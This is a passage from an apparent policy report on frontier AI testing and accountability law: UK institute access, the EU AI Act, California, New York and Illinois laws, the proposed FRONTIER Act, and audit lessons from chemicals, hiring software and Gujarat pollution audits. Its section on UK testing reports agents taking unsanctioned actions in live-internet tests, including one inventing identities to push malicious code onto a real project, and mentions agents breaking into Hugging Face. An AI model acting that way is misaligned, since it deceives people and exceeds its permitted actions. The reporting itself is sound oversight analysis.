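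It is hard to predict from this case how the government would treat the next developer. Earlier in 2026, the Department of Defense had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute may be unrelated to the directive. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* mentions later limits on access to OpenAI's newest models, which is some evidence that Anthropic was not a special case. But without a published standard, outsiders cannot check whether the government would have done the same to a company it favored.

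An unpredictable government response could make testing less useful. If researchers can't tell whether officials will ask for a patch or shut down a product, some may hesitate to share findings with them, and developers may become warier about whom they invite to test their models. There is no sign so far that this has happened, and Anthropic reacted by promising the government more access.

### What British ministers do with the findings

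The British government has no comparable leverage over the leading developers, so it uses the institute's work mainly to prepare for what their models might do. The institute passes its findings to national security agencies and the National Cyber Security Centre, which use them to protect essential services such as power and transport.

In October 2026, Narayan announced that ministers would lead an urgent effort to use frontier models to find weaknesses in government systems before attackers do. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, two pilots had already helped identify and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, and a central monitoring service had cut the time to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight. Narayan didn't attribute these improvements to any particular test. Still, a government that knows how well the next models can hack can better judge how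 quickly it must repair its systems, and it can make those repairs without the developer's agreement.

The institute also briefs the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter published on 30 November, it told him that it was "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress, but that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* reports that Burnham described the danger to MPs the same day and announced a cabinet committee on AI that he will chair. He wants other countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain hosts the G20 summit in November 2027.

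The prime minister wants independent experts to be able to check how developers manage risks. For now, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he has asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. The institute's warning reached him and changed his priorities within days, but it did not oblige any developer to do anything.

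### Should Britain put testing into law?

Calls for a British AI testing law began soon after the AI Security Institute was founded. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* argued that voluntary testing was not providing proper assurance that AI systems were safe, and that new legal powers should replace it. According to ControlAI, Peter Kyle said as technology secretary that Labour would work to make developers' commitments mandatory. But when a parliamentarian asked in October 2025 how mandatory testing would affect public safety, Narayan's reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), described the AI Security Institute's voluntary work.

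Narayan gave his fullest defence of that system on 8 July 2026, in evidence published as the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained early access to models by passing a law. Britain nevertheless had early access to the main frontier models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, and he said it was the only country besides the US that did. He credited the institute's skill, saying Britain had kept its access "as a result of capability, not statute". He didn't rule out a law, but said anyone who wanted to change a working arrangement would have to show that the replacement would work better.

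Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat on the committee, questioned whether it worked. The institute had been unable to verify GPT-5.5's final safeguards, and its tests of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had produced only interim results because it had so little time. Narayan answered that the institute had run a fairly full set of evaluations and offered to send the details. Both accounts can be true, since an evaluator can run many tests and still not have time for the most important one.

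In September, the White House asked developers to hold new models back from the institute. This damaged the minister's argument more than Maynard had, because the institute lost access even though it was as capable as it had been in July. Mint reports that Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only American organisations could have it. A British official confirmed to Bloomberg that the White House had made the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

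The loss of access was partial and short, and the institute still tested GPT-6 Astra before release. Narayan said several weeks of talks with the US government and the developers had restored access. Asked whether it would last, he told reporters that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

A British law probably would not have prevented the interruption. Parliament could forbid companies to sell a model in Britain until the institute had tested it, but it couldn't make the White House let an American company hand the model over. A developer caught between the two governments might launch late in Britain or not at all. That would give Britain some bargaining power but hurt British businesses, and the institute would learn nothing about the model in the meantime. Narayan's caution about access is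 therefore reasonable, although he was too confident about why the voluntary system worked.

Narayan's case is weaker on what happens after a bad result. When Maynard said that Britain couldn't stop the release of dangerous models, Narayan agreed. "We cannot stop those models," he said, adding that Britain couldn't stop capable models from China either and should therefore concentrate on becoming harder to hurt. He is right that a power to halt releases would leave a large gap, since anyone can download many Chinese models. But American developers run their most capable models on computers they control, so a regulator could order a company to suspend such a service in Britain. That would have some value even if other models remained available.

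The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds used a less suitable example in a Commons exchange in May, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). She said that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing over 3 million sexualised images, and asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of those images were already illegal. The institute mainly studies threats such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control over AI, so a legal right to test Grok would have helped only if Parliament had also widened what the institute tests for.

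A law would also have to settle what testers may do. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July the institute let AI agents use the real internet in 122 test runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions. One agent running on Mythos 5 invented online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The attempt failed, and the institute found no harm from any of the runs. But many customers will use agents with tools and internet access, and a law that required tests only of the bare model would miss this behaviour. If the law required realistic tests, it would also need rules to contain them.

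Pressure for legislation grew in the autumn. On 4 September, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Ten days later, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). In *AI & Human Rights*, the lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026) explain that this regulator could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones, but they doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry that uses AI. That criticism is fair for a regulator that covers both hiring software and hospital tools, but it applies less to one that deals only with a handful of frontier developers.

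In November, the committee that had questioned Narayan in July, by then renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, proposed something closer to that. *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in British safeguards. It treated the lack of a legal right to access models and the lack of a power to stop them as separate problems, and noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee action when the institute and a developer disagree about safety. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator could then require independent checks of developers' claims, pause high-risk training, and delay or prohibit a release.

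The committee would keep this regulator separate from the institute. Campaigners have long disagreed about whether to do this. ControlAI wants the institute itself to become the regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that enforcement powers would threaten the institute's standing as a trusted technical body. Developers now show the institute unfinished safeguards and tell it where they are weak, and they might be less candid with an inspector who could punish them. Separating the two bodies would protect this trust only partly, because developers would know that the institute's findings could reach the regulator. Preventing that would mean withholding findings from the only body that could act on them.

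So far the UK government has promised a law on reporting AI incidents but not one on testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that ministers will amend a cyber security bill so that organisations identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The government could learn from these reports that a model had escaped its developer's control, but the law would not give the institute a right to test that model beforehand.

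## What do current and proposed laws require after a bad result?

Gabriel Alfour's case against evaluations rests on the premise that no regulation requires outside audits or action after concerning results. Several laws now come close to requiring one or the other. The European Union's AI Act covers the largest general-purpose models, and developers can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. California passed SB 53 in 2025, New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override much of the three state laws and add stronger duties.

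A law can require a developer to publish a bad result, open its records to an outside auditor, answer or correct the finding, obey an official's order, or keep the model off the market. The American laws in force so far mostly require publication.

### Publishing the result

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has covered developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its main duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Under section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, these companies must publish a safety framework and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators need only report that.

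SB 53 comes closest to requiring a response to a bad result by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. Under section 22757.15, a large developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to the if-then commitments that developers used to make voluntarily. For example, if a framework promises that no model above a certain threshold will go on sale until an outsider has confirmed its safeguards, the developer breaks the law by releasing one without that confirmation.

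But under SB 53, developers write their own promises. If a developer's framework lets its leadership decide whether safeguards are sufficient, as OpenAI's does, the law probably requires only the leadership's approval. A precise framework therefore exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. A company can also change its promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change, so SB 53 would not stop a developer from dropping a pledge to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

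The penalty is also small. The maximum fine for one violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company with these duties, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalty, and a lawsuit might damage the company's reputation more than its finances.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, gives advice on putting SB 53 into practice and defends the law as a way to gather evidence. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, but that waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 therefore lets developers design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then check. The report adds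 that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that officials receive enough information about serious incidents. This is a good defence of SB 53 as a first step, but it means that the law's main benefit would come through later laws rather than from stopping a dangerous model now.

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, the 2025 RAISE Act, which would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The version that the legislature and Governor Kathy Hochul later agreed on dropped this ban and closely follows California's law, SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), groups SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and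 parts of the EU's AI Act as rules that generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

These laws also require developers to report serious incidents, but a bad test result, such as the discovery of a dangerous ability, usually doesn't count as one. The Illinois law, for example, counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Another category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only when this happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

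### Letting an auditor in

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Section 10(d) of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires every frontier model developer with annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party for an audit each year from 1 January 2028. The Act takes effect a year earlier. Its registration and whistleblower rules apply from then, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the Act sets no later date for reporting serious incidents or for publishing a transparency report with each new model. The duty to publish and follow a safety framework, like the audit requirement, starts in 2028.

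The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with section 10, which includes publishing a safety framework, following it, and making honest disclosures about each new model. The auditor doesn't have to test a model or judge whether the framework is strict enough, so a developer with a lax framework could pass every year by following it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using outsiders to assess catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't set a minimum amount of outside testing.

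The audit terms are better than many evaluators have obtained voluntarily. The auditor has a right to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer can still restrict note-taking and make the auditor read documents at the developer's premises. It also chooses the auditor and can choose another the following year, so the law doesn't resolve Apollo Research's worry that developers will pick undemanding auditors.

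If the audit finds that the developer deviated from the law, the report must describe how and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit provisions do not require the developer to follow the recommendations, withdraw a model, delay the next one or commission a second audit before the following year.

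A failed audit therefore matters mostly as evidence. Section 25 of the engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version of the text, sets a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer can be penalized for not having an audit or for breaking its own framework, but only the attorney general can sue. The developer may redact the audit report before the attorney general receives it, and even a request for access brings only the redacted version. METR's study at Anthropic showed that the redacted parts can be the most informative.

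The audit also isn't tied to a model's release. If a developer released a model in breach of its framework in February and its auditor finished work in December, customers would have been using the model for ten months. The prospect of being caught may make a developer more careful, but the auditor can't catch a problem before release unless the audit happens to fall just before it.

In September 2026, California began to regulate AI auditors without requiring developers to hire them. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations" (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess, and must decide when to suspend a designation. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors. CIO Dive reports that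 the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, only those on the register may offer or conduct AI audits in California.

Section 8898.4 of SB 813 states that the law doesn't require any developer to engage one of these organisations or undergo an audit, and the law imposes no liability merely for missing one of the resulting standards. Its incentive for developers is modest. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a recognised standard as relevant but not conclusive. That may persuade some companies to commission audits, but it also resembles the legal shield that Apollo warned about. Virginia is at an earlier stage. A law there asks a state commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, according to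 the Transparency Coalition, which advised lawmakers on several of these bills.

The Illinois and California laws complement each other. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors, while California will vet auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. A developer subject to both laws could use a California-approved auditor to meet Illinois's audit requirement, though neither law requires this.

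The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to requiring outside evaluations before release. A developer that signs its safety and security chapter promises to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the European market or public safety on a wide scale. Appendix 3.5 allows two exceptions. The developer can skip outside evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip them if it searched early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found no one qualified. In that case it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

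Both exceptions are reasonable. Repeating every test on a slightly altered model would be wasteful, and a developer can't hire evaluators if none are available. But the developer is the first to decide whether either exception applies, and a shortage of evaluators could make the second a common excuse. The Code is also voluntary. A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it can propose other ways of doing so.

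### Correcting what the test found

The AI Act requires developers to respond to bad results, which Cooley's description of assessment and disclosure somewhat understates. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. The developer must evaluate its model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and must "assess and mitigate" systemic risks. So if an evaluation reveals a serious danger, the developer can't lawfully just record it.

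Article 55 requires developers to respond to a bad result, but it doesn't say how much mitigation is enough or list results that rule out a release. This flexibility is useful because a jailbreak and a deceptive model need different fixes, but it also leaves developers plenty of room to argue that a minimal fix was adequate.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would specify the standard and the procedure in more detail. Section 5 applies to "very large" developers, which have had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. Each would have to hire a verifier licensed by a new Under Secretary in the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, a more demanding test than whether it has followed its own framework. The assessment would cover models used only inside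 the company as well as those on sale.

The bill defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. The developer would have to weigh harm to everyone, not only the part it would pay for. In the earlier example, a flagged model had a benefit of 10 and an expected harm to society of 47, so it would fail. A fix that removed 90% of the harm would reduce it to 4.7, and the model would pass.

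Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification of AI, praises the bill for setting one public standard and letting competing verifiers improve their methods, since a statute that prescribed particular tests would soon be out of date. But verifiers would have to estimate a real model's benefits and risks. Two competent verifiers could disagree by a large factor about the benefits, and by much more about the chance that the model helps someone kill thousands of people. A developer could also defend a considerable risk of catastrophe by predicting enormous benefits. The bill partly addresses this by requiring each verifier to submit its methods for approval when it applies for a licence.

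After an assessment, the bill sets a timetable.

- The verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months, with any corrections it recommends.
- The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or intends to do about them.
- The verifier has another seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- The developer must send the government the key findings and that opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report, and must publish a redacted copy of the report itself by the same deadline.

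This would make it much harder for a developer to ignore a finding quietly. The verifier would report directly to the government, so the developer couldn't withhold the result, and misrepresenting its response could cost the developer up to $1 million a day. The verifier would also have to describe any limits on its access. If the developer's promises turned out to be inaccurate, the verifier would have seven days to send another report.

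Section 5 requires the developer to answer recommendations but doesn't clearly require it to carry them out. Section 3 accounts for developers that don't. A verifier can lose its licence if its client turns out to have inadequate precautions, unless the verifier had recommended the right corrections and the developer failed to make them. Section 3 also tells the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might require developers to follow the verifier's advice, or they might cover only the verifier's own conduct. Whether the bill contains a full response duty therefore depends partly on how the Under Secretary interprets that phrase.

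The verifier's incentives are also mixed. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". The bill's main sanction for a bad verifier is the loss of its licence. Section 5(q) protects a licensed verifier from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it assessed, except for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct. Few organisations might accept the work without some protection. Under this section, however, a careless verifier could lose its business but would rarely have to compensate anyone. The developer also still chooses which licensed verifier to hire.

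Developers below the top tier would have a lighter duty. Section 4(c) would require an annual compliance audit of any developer with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years. Its wording closely follows the Illinois law. It too would allow 30 days for publication and would not require developers to adopt the auditor's recommendations. It would improve on the Illinois law by giving the Under Secretary unredacted copies of whatever the developer published.

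### Obeying an order

The European Commission can intervene if a developer doesn't correct a problem voluntarily. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents under Article 91 of the AI Act and conduct its own evaluation under Article 92, either to check compliance or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and, unlike UK AISI, can require access to the model, including its source code.

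Article 93 then lets the Commission ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, a fine of 3%, or about 11 days' turnover, is far heavier than the penalties in California and Illinois.

The Commission can ask for measures to reduce a systemic risk only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, so someone else's alarming test result is not enough. It may first hold a structured dialogue, in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. These steps protect developers from hasty decisions based on a faulty test, but they take time, and the Act doesn't make developers wait for them before releasing a model. The Commission has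 had these powers too briefly for anyone to judge how firmly it will use them.

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the US Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement, for up to 45 days. The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger left no time for that. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and each renewal would require new findings.

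Disobeying an order could cost $10 million a day. The smallest company in the bill's top tier earns about $4.6 million a day, so it would lose money by keeping a forbidden model on sale. People who wilfully disobeyed an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

This power may come too late. A verifier might find a developer's precautions inadequate months before anyone could call the danger imminent. During that time the developer would have to keep answering reports, but the bill gives the Secretary no clear power to order a fix. If anyone can download the model's weights, an order issued once the danger is imminent could be almost useless, because the developer can't recall the copies.

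The bill's definitions might weaken this objection. The bill defines "imminent catastrophic risk" as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now, but the disaster itself could still be some way off. A court might accept that reading or insist on the ordinary meaning of "imminent". The Secretary could expect a legal challenge to any final order, and so might be reluctant to issue the first one that relies on the literal reading.

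Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been law in June 2026, officials with that concern about Fable 5 could not have relied on export controls. They would have had to describe the danger, state what would end the order, and offer a hearing at which the government had to justify the order. Anthropic had none of these protections. But the directive cited national security, and officials might still argue that they can use a different law on that ground. It is also doubtful that the narrow bypass Anthropic described would have met the bill's definition of a catastrophe.

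### Keeping the model off the market

None of these laws sets a test score above which a developer may not release its model. The Code of Practice comes closest to a general rule. Its signatories promise to set criteria for acceptable risk in advance and to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it, and then reassess the risks. SB 53 can produce a similar result if a developer's framework contains such a promise. Under both, the developer judges whether its own model passes, at least at first.

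The laws differ in who can second-guess that judgement. In the EU, the Commission can investigate whether a signatory mitigated the risk and ask it to withdraw the model. In California, the attorney general can sue a company that violates its framework, but would find it hard to win if the framework gives the company wide discretion. New York's abandoned ban would have let a court decide whether the risk of a release was unreasonable, whatever the developer's framework allowed. The ban might have been hard to apply, since developers wouldn't have known in advance what a judge would consider unreasonable, but the final law has nothing to replace it.

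### What the FRONTIER Act would do to the state laws

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that it had five original cosponsors from both parties. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

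Section 9 would bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers about catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the section's targets. States could still regulate people who use AI systems, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases.

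For the largest developers, this would probably mean stricter rules than they face now. No state requires anyone to judge whether their precautions are adequate, and none can suspend a model under these laws. But a company with revenue of $600 million a year that trains a frontier model and spends less than $1 billion on AI over three years would need an audit under Illinois law and not under the federal bill. The bill would also cover some companies that Illinois law does not, such as a start-up that spends heavily on AI but has little revenue.

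If the ban on state rules applied immediately, there might be a period with neither state nor federal audits. The first federal compliance audits would be due a year after the bill became law, and assessments by licensed verifiers would be due a year after the first verifier with room for clients got its licence. Illinois had already planned for a federal law in a less drastic way. Section 17 of its Act lets developers comply by meeting federal rules if those rules are at least substantially equivalent and include independent audits.

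The table compares the laws as they stood in late 2026. It leaves out the White House accord, which has no legal force.

| Law | Status | Audit duty | Response duty | Who enforces | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; the Code is voluntary | Outside evaluators for signatories of the Code, with two exceptions; the Commission can also run its own evaluation | Mitigate systemic risks, and obey Commission requests | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
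| California SB 53 | In force | None | Only what the developer's framework promises | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Enacted | None; they regulate auditors | None | State agencies | No penalty for developers that skip an audit | SB 813 criteria due by January 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Enacted | None | Only what the developer's framework promises | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
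| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Enacted | Annual compliance audit | Publish the audit; otherwise only what the framework promises | Attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million, in the engrossed bill | January 2027; audits January 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in the House | Annual compliance audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers | Answer the verifier's recommendations, and obey emergency orders | Commerce Department, US attorney general and participating state attorneys general | $1 million a day; $10 million a day for breaking an order | About a year after enactment for the first audits |

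### One bad result under four laws

Suppose a developer large enough to be covered by all of these laws plans to launch a model in two weeks. An outside evaluator reports that the model can take over a well-defended company network without human help, and that a universal jailbreak gets past the model's safeguards. The developer patches the jailbreak. The evaluator has no time to repeat its attack, but the developer's leadership decides the safeguards are now sufficient.

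In California, the developer can probably launch on schedule. It must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and it can't make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Launching breaks the law only if the developer promised something more in its framework, such as a successful retest by an outsider, and a well-advised company may have avoided that promise.

In Illinois from 2028, the launch would proceed in the same way. At the next annual audit, the auditor could read the evaluator's full report and check whether the leadership had followed the framework when it approved the patch. If it had not, the public would be able to read a redacted account within 30 days of the audit's completion, and the attorney general could seek a penalty. If the framework left the decision to the leadership's judgement, the developer would probably pass the audit.

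In the EU, the developer would have to show that the patch mitigated the risk. As a signatory of the Code, it would also have to decide whether the remaining risk was acceptable without the retest, and include the evaluator's available report in the documents it gives the Commission. The Commission could then test the model itself and ask for stronger safeguards or a withdrawal. The Commission would probably not finish in two weeks, so European customers might use the model for some time before it issued an order. An honest developer might delay the launch anyway, because a recall would cost more than a retest.

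Under the FRONTIER Act, the outcome would depend on the developer's licensed verifier. If the verifier learned of the finding at once and concluded that its last favourable assessment was no longer valid, it would have seven days to send a new report to the developer and the government. The developer would then have seven days to answer, which would take it to the planned launch date, and the verifier would have seven more to judge the answer. The developer could therefore launch before anyone outside the company had given an opinion on the patch. If the verifier instead decided that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within three days, and the Secretary could then stop the launch but would not have to.

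## What do audits in other industries show?

The new AI laws are too recent to judge by their results, but factories, employers and online platforms have been audited for longer. None of them is much like a frontier developer. However, their audit systems lacked different things (penalties, honest auditors, a clear scope), which makes it easier to see what each of these features contributes.

### Self-regulation in the chemical industry

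In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989, its American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, on matters such as preparing for emergencies and preventing pollution.

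The codes required companies to follow certain practices but set no targets. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but could decide by how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent the result to the association with its chief executive's signature, and no outsider had to check it. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but in the 1990s it never did. Developers' safety frameworks worked much the same way before California made them enforceable.

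King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cleaned up faster than other chemical companies. They used US government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, covering 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 firms. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and line of business.

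In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members, and the difference was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when King and Lenox used a stricter method based on how firms changed after joining or leaving, but few firms did either, so there was little data for this method. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm.

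The industry as a whole cut its weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn outsiders' attention to non-members. They also found that members were dirtier than similar firms when the programme began. A company with a poor record had good reason to join, because it could point to its membership after an accident and outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was making any effort.

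The study was observational, so members may have differed from other firms in ways the data didn't capture. For instance, they may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The study also measured only emissions, and the programme may have done more for worker safety or transport.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the American nuclear industry's own safety body. The institute twice gave its assessment of a member to the government regulator, which then inspected the member itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Joseph Rees, who studied both programmes, judged the nuclear one highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He thought that having a "regulatory gorilla in the closet" helped. But nuclear operators were also few and competed less with each other, so the programme's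 success may not be entirely due to the regulator. UK AISI, by comparison, has almost no regulator to which it could refer a developer.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, often by scoring candidates. Officials issued their final guidance in April 2023, according to IAPP's *Practical considerations for bias audits under NYC Local Law 144*. An employer may use such a tool only if it has been audited for bias within the past year. *BABL AI*, a case study of a firm that does these audits, reports that the results must be public. But the law doesn't require the employer to change or abandon a tool that does badly.

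The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 17 practitioners and experts and could identify only around 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. It concluded that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create an auditing system that made hiring fairer.

The small number doesn't show how many employers broke the law, because many could argue that it didn't apply to them. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says that whether the law applies depends heavily on the facts of each case, including how much weight an employer gives to the software's output. An employer that decides its tool is outside the law has nothing to publish, and a job applicant can't easily tell whether the employer was right. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) says the city probably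 defined the law too narrowly to change what employers do.

Having to publish audit results was another deterrent. Anti-discrimination law applies to hiring software, so an employer that publishes a bad result may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that companies worried about this and about readers misunderstanding the statistics. An employer could avoid both problems by concluding that the audit law didn't cover its software.

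The fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or nearly $550,000 for a single violation that lasts a year, but they deter an employer only if it expects the city to impose them. In January 2026, almost three years after the final guidance, DLA Piper told clients that they might now see stricter enforcement, following a critical audit of the law itself.

So few audits took place in New York that it is weak evidence that audits without consequences are useless, though people sometimes cite it as proof. It shows more clearly that an audit requirement can fail before any audit begins, if companies decide for themselves whether it applies and seldom face consequences for deciding wrongly. The AI laws are less exposed to this problem. Illinois's audit requirement depends on a developer's revenue and on whether it trains a frontier model, and the handful of well-known companies that meet both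 criteria would find it hard to deny either.

### Who picks the auditor in Gujarat

The best evidence on auditors themselves comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, its most polluting factories have had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year and measure what came out of its chimneys and drains.

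Some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though the rules looked strict. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but doing the work properly at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000. Under the rules, an audit firm couldn't work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and a factory that filed no audit risked closure.

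Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 factories in two industrial regions that they judged subject to the audit rule. They randomly put about half of them under new terms for two years and left the others under the old ones. The new terms had four parts:

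- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Independent engineers went back without warning to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned more.

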